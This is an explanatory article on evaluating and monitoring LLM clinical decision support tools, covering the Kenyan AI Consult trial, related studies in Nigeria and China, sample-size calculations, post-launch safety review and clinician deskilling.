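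This was a cluster-randomized trial, meaning that the team randomly assigned groups of patients instead of individuals. Each group was all the patients of one clinician. If clinicians had used the tool for only half of their patients, they would have applied its lessons to the other half, making the two halves look more alike than they should. For example, a clinician who sees a red alert about a missing malaria test will probably remember the test for the next feverish patient. Assigning whole clinics would also have stopped lessons from spreading between colleagues in different groups, but it would have left only 16 clinics to compare.

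Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Two family physicians reviewed each reported event. The reviewers, research assistants and patients did not know which clinicians had the tool.

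### Why the crude and adjusted results point in opposite directions

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). But after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were an estimated 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), though the difference was not statistically significant. The estimate corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to one more.

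The crude percentages can favour one arm and the adjusted result the other because the mix of clinics differed between the arms. Clinicians with the tool saw 329 of 353 patients at the Kawangware clinic, but only 90 of 675 at the Pipeline clinic.

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 72 of 3,000 (2.4%) |
| Clinic B, healthier patients | 45 of 3,000 (1.5%) | 12 of 1,000 (1.2%) |
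| Both clinics | 75 of 4,000 (1.9%) | 84 of 4,000 (2.1%) |

The tool prevents a fifth of failures in each clinic, but it looks harmful in the combined totals because most of the patients it was used for come from clinic A. Adjusting for clinic means comparing patients mainly with others at the same clinic.

A single clinician can also distort the crude figures. If one clinician with the tool saw 400 patients and 20 of them had a treatment failure, that clinician would account for a fifth of the failures in the arm. A statistical model that allows for differences between clinicians gives such a clinician less weight.

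The adjusted result is therefore the better guide, but the trial's main tables do not report failures by clinic, so readers cannot trace the reversal to particular sites. The estimates favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics, which fits the explanation. However, with an average of about 12 failures per clinic, the team used a method that pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so the 14 estimates are not independent. Randomizing half of the clinicians within each clinic, as the earlier study did, would have avoided much of the imbalance.

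The team lost contact with 61 patients in the arm with the tool and 29 in the arm without it. If treatment failed for one in ten of these patients, there would be about six more failures with the tool and three more without it, which would not change the conclusion.

The effect did not clearly differ between children and adults, or between day and night visits. These comparisons are weak, since only 356 patients came at night and about seven of them would be expected to have a treatment failure. The trial report gives no results by language or income, so it provides little evidence on whether clinicians using the tool narrow or widen gaps between patient groups.

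### What else the trial measured

The panel of family physicians also rated the records of 2,000 visits. The table shows adjusted odds ratios, where a value above 1 means the outcome was more likely with the tool.

| Outcome | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Better-rated diagnosis in the record | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| More comprehensive notes | 1.68 (1.24 to 2.27) |
| Better-rated treatment plan in the record | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |
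| Correct use of antibiotics | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |
| High patient satisfaction | 1.02 (0.70 to 1.49) |

The tool clearly improved what clinicians wrote. The other three outcomes showed no clear change, but the interval for antibiotics is wide enough to include a large effect in either direction.

Consultations took a median of 11 minutes in both arms, and 95% of the patients surveyed thought the length was right. In the earlier study, visits were more than three minutes longer with the tool.

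Spending on antibiotics was $3.71 per patient with the tool and $3.85 without it, an adjusted saving of $0.15. Running GPT-4o cost about $0.04 per patient. That figure excludes the cost of building the tool into the health record and maintaining it. The saving is encouraging, but the team looked for it only after the trial and compared several categories of medicine.

Some features of the trial may have hidden a benefit. Clinicians in both arms worked side by side and could share advice. Many in the control arm had probably used an earlier version of AI Consult, because Penda's staff were using it in nearly half of visits by late 2024. Penda also audits its care regularly, which leaves less room for improvement than in many public clinics. GPT-4o is far behind the models of late 2026, so a current model might do better.

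### How clinicians responded to severe alerts

The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated 91.8% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the alerts fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. The panel judged 71.6% of these responses unjustified.

Clinicians completely ignored only 232 alerts, so at least 484 of the 716 unjustified responses came from clinicians who had followed at least some of the advice. For example, a clinician might have changed the drug but not ordered the recommended test. The last figure is therefore not the share of alerts that clinicians wrongly ignored. If the panel was right, better use of the same alerts might have had a larger effect on patients.

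The panel may have been too harsh because it worked from written records, while the clinician may have known that the patient had the test elsewhere last week or could not pay for it. The sample also contains only problems that the tool flagged, so it cannot show how often a dangerous plan got a green tick. Reviews of all the tool's advice are more informative about its safety. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a review of this kind covering an earlier period, found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of visits.

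### How many patients a trial needs

Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Halving failures is a lot to expect from advice that clinicians are free to ignore. A fall from 2.0% to 1.6% would be more realistic and still worth having at four cents a patient. The formula used earlier for comparing patient groups gives the number of patients needed in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting it:

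n = 7.85 × (0.020 × 0.980 + 0.016 × 0.984) / 0.004² ≈ 17,300

This assumes that every patient provides independent information. In a cluster-randomized trial they do not, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. The intracluster correlation (ICC) measures this similarity as the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clinicians. The number of patients has to grow by a factor called the design effect:

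design effect = 1 + (patients per clinician − 1) × ICC

The Kenyan trial analyzed about 91 patients per clinician. With an assumed ICC of 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 90 × 0.01, or 1.9, and the trial would need about 33,000 patients and 360 clinicians in each arm. The Kenyan team assumed a design effect of 1.5, which would require about 26,000 patients in each arm. If whole clinics were the clusters, each would have about 584 patients, and the same ICC would give a design effect of 6.8.

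With roughly 4,700 patients per arm, the trial had only about a one in five chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.6%, so its result is good evidence against a very large benefit but weak evidence against a modest one. Agweyu and colleagues partly attribute this to a lower failure rate than they expected, but the 2.0% in the control arm is exactly what they planned for. The trial was small mainly because they designed it to detect a very large effect.

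Running the trial for longer with the same clinicians would not have solved this, because 52 clinicians with an ICC of 0.01 can provide no more information than 52 / 0.01, or 5,200, independent patients, however many patients they see. A larger trial would have to recruit more clinicians.

### Why no safety signal is not proof of safety

Thirty-three patients in the trial had a serious adverse event, of whom 27 went to hospital and six died. Independent reviewers linked none of these events to the tool. In the main analysis, 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it died or went to hospital, an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77. The confidence interval runs from 0.30 to 1.94, so the tool could have greatly reduced the odds of these outcomes or nearly doubled them.

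Even if the tool seriously harmed none of the 4,693 patients, the true rate of serious harm could plausibly be as high as 3 / 4,693, or about 64 per 100,000 patients. Reviewers may also miss harm caused by the tool. To attribute a death to the tool, they have to work out what the clinician would have done without it, which is especially difficult when a green tick reassured the clinician enough to stop looking for problems.

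Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in their abstract, but later caution that the lack of a difference is not evidence of equal safety. Evaluators should set a limit on extra harm in advance, as with gaps between patient groups, and check that the whole confidence interval lies below it. Suppose 0.4% of patients normally die or go to hospital, and the limit is an extra 0.2 percentage points. Ruling out a larger increase would take about 12,000 patients per arm, before allowing for clustering.

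Showing that a tool prevents such events is even harder. Two academics ran simulations for the Kenyan team and found that detecting modest differences in rare events would require more than 100,000 patients. The team decided not to extend the trial.

### Whether better notes mean better care

The University of Birmingham, where several of the researchers work, titled its press release *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The evidence for this claim is mainly the panel's ratings of the records. Better notes have some value in themselves, since the next clinician can see what happened and why. But AI Consult let clinicians copy its suggestions into the record, so a well-written plan might reflect GPT-4o's wording more than what the clinician did for the patient.

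In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested how far ratings of notes can mislead. They worked with 21 community health workers at two clinics in the city of Kano, Nigeria. For each of 660 patients, a health worker wrote a care plan, received feedback from an LLM and revised the plan. A physician then independently examined and treated the same patient, and afterwards compared the health worker's two plans without being told which was the revised one.

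Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and after 95% of visits they said that the LLM had helped them provide better care. But the physicians saw almost no improvement, finding an error in 64% of the original plans and 63% of the revised ones. The revised plans left out a needed medicine slightly less often (36% vs. 38%) but included more tests that the physicians considered of little use.

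Laboratory results provided a check that did not depend on anyone's opinion. After the feedback, health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anemia and urinary infections. They did not detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions.

Academic physicians who read only the notes gave more favourable ratings than the treating physicians did. The table compares both groups' ratings for the same 59 patients. The team chose these patients because the treating physicians saw a large potential for harm or a large change between the plans.

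| | Academic physicians, from the notes | Treating physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Original plans with an error | 63% | 93% |
| Change after LLM feedback | 16 points fewer | 4 points fewer (not significant) |
| Revised plan judged less harmful | About 38% | About 34% |
| Original plan judged less harmful | About 13% | About 41% |

Much of the disagreement was about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic physicians had more training and may have better understood the long-term risks, but the treating physicians had met the patients and may have known that some would not keep up a more aggressive treatment. The laboratory results cannot show which group was right, because none of the tests concerned blood pressure.

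The health workers followed about a third of the LLM's recommendations, but were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's.

In both countries, reviewers preferred the records written with an LLM, but measures that did not depend on the records changed little. The Kenyan improvement may still be real, especially since the adjusted failure rate fell, but the ratings alone do not establish it.

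### Shorter visits in two Chinese hospitals

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested a chatbot that patients use before they see a specialist. It asks about their symptoms, then sends the specialist a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The team could randomize individual patients because each report concerns only one patient, and the specialist learns little from it about the next. The analysis covered 2,069 patients and 111 specialists in two hospitals in western China.

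Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes for patients who used the chatbot on their own and 4.4 minutes for those who did not. Specialists spent about 11 seconds longer reading the report, so they saved about a minute per patient overall. But patients spent 3.5 minutes with the chatbot before the consultation, so their total time rose by more than two minutes.

Specialists' average rating of how well the report supported care rose from 1.7 to 3.7 out of 5. Basu (2026), *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a commentary on the trial, objects mainly to the comparison behind this result. The control report contained only the patient's age and sex, so almost any structured report would have scored better, and specialists could easily tell the two apart. Basu also points out that the trial did not test whether diagnoses were right or whether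 patients came to harm. A consultation might take three minutes instead of four because the doctor was efficient or because the doctor missed a question.

Tao and colleagues checked whether specialists had copied the chatbot. A computer model could barely distinguish the notes of patients who had used the chatbot from those of patients who had not. That is mildly reassuring, but it does not show what specialists did when the chatbot was wrong.

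| | Kenya | Nigeria | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who used the LLM | Clinical officers | Community health workers | Patients |
| Comparison | Clinicians with and without the tool | Each plan before and after feedback | Patients with and without the chatbot |
| Could the LLM affect treatment? | Yes | No | Yes, through the report |
| Main measure | Treatment failure within 14 days | Physicians' ratings and laboratory tests | Consultation time and ratings |
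| Main result | No clear difference | Little or no improvement | Shorter visits, better ratings |

### Choosing an outcome

McKinney and colleagues describe a trade-off between outcomes that evaluators can clearly attribute to an LLM and those that matter most to patients, such as death. The Chinese trial had a clear result for consultation time, which the tool could affect directly, while the Kenyan trial had an uncertain result for an outcome that matters more to patients.

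Tools for a single serious problem involve less conflict. *AI-based clinical decision support systems for antibiotic therapy in common adult infections* describes a pneumonia tool, not based on an LLM, that 16 US hospitals introduced at different times. Among 6,848 emergency patients, the odds of dying within 30 days fell by 38% afterwards. Prescribing in line with guidelines rose only from 83.5% to 90.2%, so other changes over the same period may explain part of the fall in deaths.

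*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomized trial of another kind of AI, which warned physicians when a heart tracing suggested a high risk of death. Among 15,965 patients, 3.6% died within 90 days with the warnings and 4.3% without them. The benefit was mainly among patients the AI had classified as high-risk.

A general-purpose tool is used for every kind of patient, and most of them will recover whatever the clinician does. Suppose 5% of a clinic's patients have pneumonia, and a tool halves their rate of treatment failure from 10% to 5% but helps nobody else. If the clinic's overall failure rate fell from 2.0% to 1.75% as a result, a trial would need about 46,000 patients per arm to detect the change. A trial that measured failure only among pneumonia patients would need about 430 of them per arm, who could be recruited from about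 8,600 clinic patients per arm. These sample sizes ignore clustering. Evaluators of a general-purpose tool should therefore choose in advance a few conditions where good advice is likely to matter, and measure an outcome suited to each.

Researchers should also check that better care cannot make the outcome look worse. In the Kenyan trial, a patient who returned with unresolved symptoms counted as a treatment failure. If AI Consult reminded clinicians to tell patients when to come back, some of those returns might have resulted from good care. Reporting each part of a combined outcome separately makes this problem easier to spot.

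The six clinics, with 40 clinicians and 40 suitable patients a week, are too small for a trial of patient outcomes. If 10% of their patients return within 14 days with unresolved symptoms, and the tool could reduce this to 8%, the trial would need about 3,200 independent patients per arm to detect the difference. With 20 clinicians per arm and an ICC of 0.01, the clinics could never enroll the equivalent of more than 2,000 per arm, so they would have to run the trial jointly with other clinics.

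On their own, the clinics could test whether the tool raises the share of prescriptions that fit the local guideline from 75% to 85%. Clinicians' prescribing habits differ more than their patients' recoveries do, so an ICC of 0.05 is a safer assumption. The clinics would then need about 1,230 patients, which would take around seven months. A pharmacist who does not know which clinicians have the tool could judge the drug and dose each patient received, so better-written notes would not affect the result.

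## Monitoring after the system goes live

An evaluation covers one version of a tool, used by particular clinicians on particular patients. All three change after launch, so a tool that passed every test in January may give dangerous advice by June, even if nobody at the clinic has modified it.

### Why results expire

The supplier may replace the underlying model or edit its built-in instructions. Even a small edit can matter. In the triage audit, adding one instruction made GPT-4.1 Nano's ratings much less stable. Patil and colleagues point out that suppliers of commercial models sometimes don't disclose an exact version number. They recommend that researchers record the supplier's version label, the dates of use and any announced changes, and keep a set of representative outputs. A clinic that does the same can spot unannounced changes by comparing new answers with the saved ones.

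Patients and guidelines change too. If bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic and the local guideline drops it, a tool that still recommends the drug is now wrong.

Clinicians also change how they use a tool. The share of consultations using AI Consult rose at nearly all of Penda Health's Kenyan clinics between July and September 2024, according to *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*. At one clinic, it rose from 29% to 45%. If clinicians first use a tool for puzzling cases and later for routine ones, its error rate can change even if the software does not.

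### Rerunning a fixed set of cases

The six clinics have 300 vignettes from their pre-launch tests. They can rerun these whenever the supplier announces a change, the version label changes, or someone edits the instructions or the documents the tool searches. A monthly rerun would also catch unannounced changes. The clinics should not share the vignettes with the supplier, who could then tune the tool to them. When the guideline changes, clinicians need to update the answer key before the next rerun, or up-to-date answers will be marked wrong.

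After a known change, clinicians should read all 300 answers, which takes ten hours at two minutes each. For a routine monthly rerun, software can flag answers where the drug, dose, duration or tests have changed, and clinicians can read those plus a random sample of the rest.

A rerun fails if the tool misses any of the original pass marks, so one severe error is enough. The clinics should also compare the two versions case by case. Suppose the old version got 285 of the 300 cases right and the new one gets 273, or 91%, which still meets the 90% mark. But 20 answers have changed from right to wrong and eight from wrong to right. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time. The clinics should count this as a failure too, at least until clinicians have read the 20 newly wrong answers and judged them harmless.

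After a failed rerun, the clinics either stay on the old version or switch the tool off. They can stay on the old version only if the supplier lets them, so the contract should require notice of updates and allow the clinics to delay them. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, published in 2025 by CHAI and the Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, advises hospitals buying a tool to discuss who will be responsible for monitoring it. It also recommends a clear channel for suppliers to report updates that might call for an unplanned check.

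### A safety review of live advice

Vignettes can't show how the tool handles patients unlike those they describe, so clinicians also need to review the advice it gives in real visits. The Kenyan safety review did this for the first version of AI Consult, which clinicians opened with a button.

The researchers drew a random sample of visits from July to September 2024, keeping each age group in proportion, and analyzed 1,469 of them. They included only visits in which the clinician asked for the comprehensive version of the advice, so the results may not apply to the short summaries that clinicians usually chose.

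Penda recruited 30 Kenyan physicians as graders and trained them for half a day. Each then graded 30 practice cases, and the researchers compared the grades with answers agreed on by four of their team. All the physicians passed, but the standard was lenient because it allowed small disagreements on up to half of the ratings. In the actual review, a grader compared the clinician's first notes, the advice and the final record. A second physician independently graded a random tenth of the visits.

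| Finding | Visits |
|---|---|
| First notes already raised a safety concern | 547 of 1,469 (37%) |
| Advice fully or partly reduced a risk in those notes | 118 |
| Advice included an actively harmful recommendation | 115 of 1,469 (7.8%) |
| Harmful advice fully reflected in the final record | 25 of 115 |
| Harmful advice partly reflected | 42 of 115 |
| Harmful advice not acted on | 48 of 115 |

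Of the 115 harmful recommendations, 67 (58%) reached the final record at least in part. The researchers compare this with 22% for beneficial advice and conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice.

That comparison is weak because the 58% counts any trace of the harmful advice, while the 22% appears to be the share of risky first notes that the advice made safer. Counting only full effects, the 58% falls to 22% (25 of 115) and the 22% falls to 12% (67 of 547). The researchers also audited the 37 recommendations graded as major safety concerns. Many reflected judgement calls, and most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. Such an error could reach the final record without the clinician adopting anything from the tool. The evidence that clinicians didn't use good advice is clearer. In 362 visits, they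 kept a potentially harmful plan although the tool had given helpful guidance.

Penda's clinical quality team checked follow-up records and incident reports and found that none of the harmful advice had hurt a patient. A patient who got worse and went to another clinic might not appear in those records.

By the time the review appeared in March 2026, Penda had already rebuilt the tool to run in the background, so the 7.8% applies to a version its clinicians had stopped using.

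### What a clean sample can rule out

Suppose reviewers at the six clinics read 300 randomly chosen answers and find no severe errors. The true rate could still be about 1%. To see why, find the error rate p at which a sample of n answers would be clean only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if 300 answers contain no severe errors, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/300, or 1%. The clinics see about 40 suitable patients a week, so a 1% rate would mean about 20 severe errors a year. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take 3,000 answers without a severe error, or nearly a year and a half of patients. Similarly, no injuries were found among the 67 Kenyan patients whose records reflected harmful advice, but the true injury rate in such cases could still be as high as about 4%.

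The rule assumes that reviewers recognise every severe error and that the tool stays the same. If reviewers recognise only half of the severe errors, the limit for 300 clean answers rises to 2%. If the supplier updated the tool halfway through, only the last 150 answers come from the current version, and the limit is again 2%.

At 25 answers a month, the clinics would need a year to read 300, and the supplier may have changed the model by then. The clinics could instead read every answer for the first two months and after each major update, then switch to a monthly random sample.

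### Why reviewing flagged cases misses omissions

Reading only the answers that clinicians have rejected or reported takes less time, but it mostly finds errors that are easy to see. Suppose 1,000 answers contain five severe errors of commission and 15 of omission. Clinicians notice four of the five harmful recommendations, because the wrong drug appears on the screen, but only two of the 15 omissions. Reviewers who read only the flagged answers would find six errors and miss 14, of which 13 are omissions. They would also conclude that most of the tool's severe errors are harmful recommendations, when omissions are three times as common.

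A random sample of 200 answers would contain about four severe errors, three of them omissions. Omissions were the most common failure in NOHARM and in the hospital audit by Chen and colleagues, so reviewers need the patient's record as well as the answer to tell what is missing.

One of CHAI's safety metrics, the share of outputs that clinicians override for safety reasons, has the same weakness. Flagged cases are still worth a quick review because they can reveal a serious problem within hours, but the clinics should leave those cases out when calculating an error rate from the random sample.

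### What to track each month, and when to pause

Under the clinics' plan, the medical director suspends live use after a severe error. A monthly report could add limits for the other measures.

| Measure | Investigate if | Pause if |
|---|---|---|
| Share of eligible visits in which clinicians use the tool | It changes by 15 points | – |
| Share of answers overridden, with reasons | It changes by 10 points | – |
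| Harm reports, including near misses | There is any report | The error was severe, even if nobody was hurt |
| Random sample of answers | Reviewers find a moderate error | Reviewers find a severe error |
| Difference in error rates between patient groups, last six months | It exceeds 5 points | The whole 90% confidence interval is above 5 points |
| Rerun of the fixed cases | – | It fails and the old version is unavailable |

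The limits that trigger an investigation need to be wide enough to allow for chance variation. If clinicians normally override 20% of about 170 answers a month, the override rate will often move by up to six percentage points by chance.

The override rate is hard to interpret on its own. If it falls from 20% to 8%, the tool may have improved or clinicians may have stopped checking. If the random sample contains as many errors as before, clinicians are probably checking less.

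Averages can also hide differences between patients. In the Kenyan review, harmful advice reached the record in 13 of 15 visits by patients aged 40 to 59, but in 25 of 56 by those aged 18 to 39. These groups are small and chance may explain part of the difference, but the difference would justify a closer look. The six clinics see only about 26 patients a month who need an interpreter, so the table uses six months of data. Rerunning the paired vignettes from the counterfactual audit gives a faster check after an update.

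Pausing after any severe error suits a narrow tool with few users, but would not work for a general-purpose tool used across a large hospital. The lowest rate of potential severe harm on NOHARM was 2.9% of cases, and at that rate even the six clinics would have to pause the tool about once a week. A large hospital would need a limit on the rate of severe errors, based on how often its doctors make such errors without the tool.

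The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *AI Governance* recommends making clear who has control, how staff report harm and how problems are escalated. At the six clinics, the medical director needs a deputy for nights and holidays, and both must be able to switch the tool off without calling a meeting. Before switching it back on, they should know what caused the error and see the corrected version pass when the tests are rerun.

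### Whether clinicians lose skill

A pause is only safe if clinicians can still work well without the tool. The best-known evidence that they may not comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible polyps on live video. Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma, a type of precancerous growth. It fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

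The fall remained after statistical adjustment, but nobody randomized the endoscopists or the patients. Once the centres had AI, the patients examined without it may have differed from earlier ones. Seasonal variation or an existing trend could also explain some of the fall, and the study had no comparison group of endoscopists without AI.

Detecting polyps is also very different from what an LLM does. An endoscopist who expects the software to highlight polyps may search the screen less carefully. A doctor who uses an LLM might instead lose the habit of listing other diagnoses or checking for drug interactions. The colonoscopy results can't show whether or how quickly that happens.

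Sánchez's literature search, published in October 2026, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study, and found none for LLM users. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026) describes the evidence as scarce even for polyp detection. The Kenyan safety review raises the possibility that clinicians also learn from an LLM's repeated prompts, but three months of records were too few to tell.

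The six clinics could test whether clinicians lose skill by giving them vignettes to solve without the tool before launch and again six months later. They would need two sets of cases, with half the clinicians starting on each, so that a difference in difficulty isn't mistaken for a loss of skill. Some cases should involve tasks the tool does well, such as spotting drug interactions, because clinicians are most likely to stop practising those. If three clinics start using the tool six months after the others, their clinicians can serve as the comparison group that the Polish study lacked.

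By the formula used earlier, the clinics would need roughly 770 decisions at each point, or about 19 from each of the 40 clinicians, to detect a fall from 80% to 74% of plans correct, which is about the size of the colonoscopy result. Comparing the clinics that have started with those that haven't would take more decisions. Trainees who have always had the tool have no earlier score, so the clinics would have to compare them with previous trainees at the same stage.

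### What health-system bodies ask for

The 2025 guidance from the Joint Commission and CHAI advises hospitals to test their AI tools regularly, compare outputs with known results, build a dashboard and report continuing errors to leaders and suppliers. Tools that inform clinical decisions need more frequent checks than administrative ones. Hospitals should handle unsafe recommendations, biased outputs and sharp declines in performance after an update as they would other patient safety events, and share reports confidentially with an independent body so others can learn from them. Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy institute at Duke University, notes that the usual definition of a patient safety event includes omissions that could cause harm. The clinics' reporting form should therefore include space to record what the tool left out as well as what it got wrong.

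In May 2026, CHAI (2026) released playbooks in eight areas to help hospitals put the guidance into practice. CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a summary for community clinics, advises setting up performance alerts and incident reporting, and deciding in advance when to retire a tool. It states that 72% of health systems use or are piloting AI tools, but fewer than 30% have a formal framework for governing them.

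The Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification the following week (Healthcare Innovation, *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*). Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey announced in July that it was the first health network to earn it (Hackensack Meridian Health, *HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI*, 2026). The certificate covers how an organization manages AI and does not validate individual products (Fierce Healthcare, *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*), so customers' certification is not evidence that a supplier's tool works. The 2025 guidance gives no error rate at which a hospital should pause a tool, so hospitals have to set that limit themselves.
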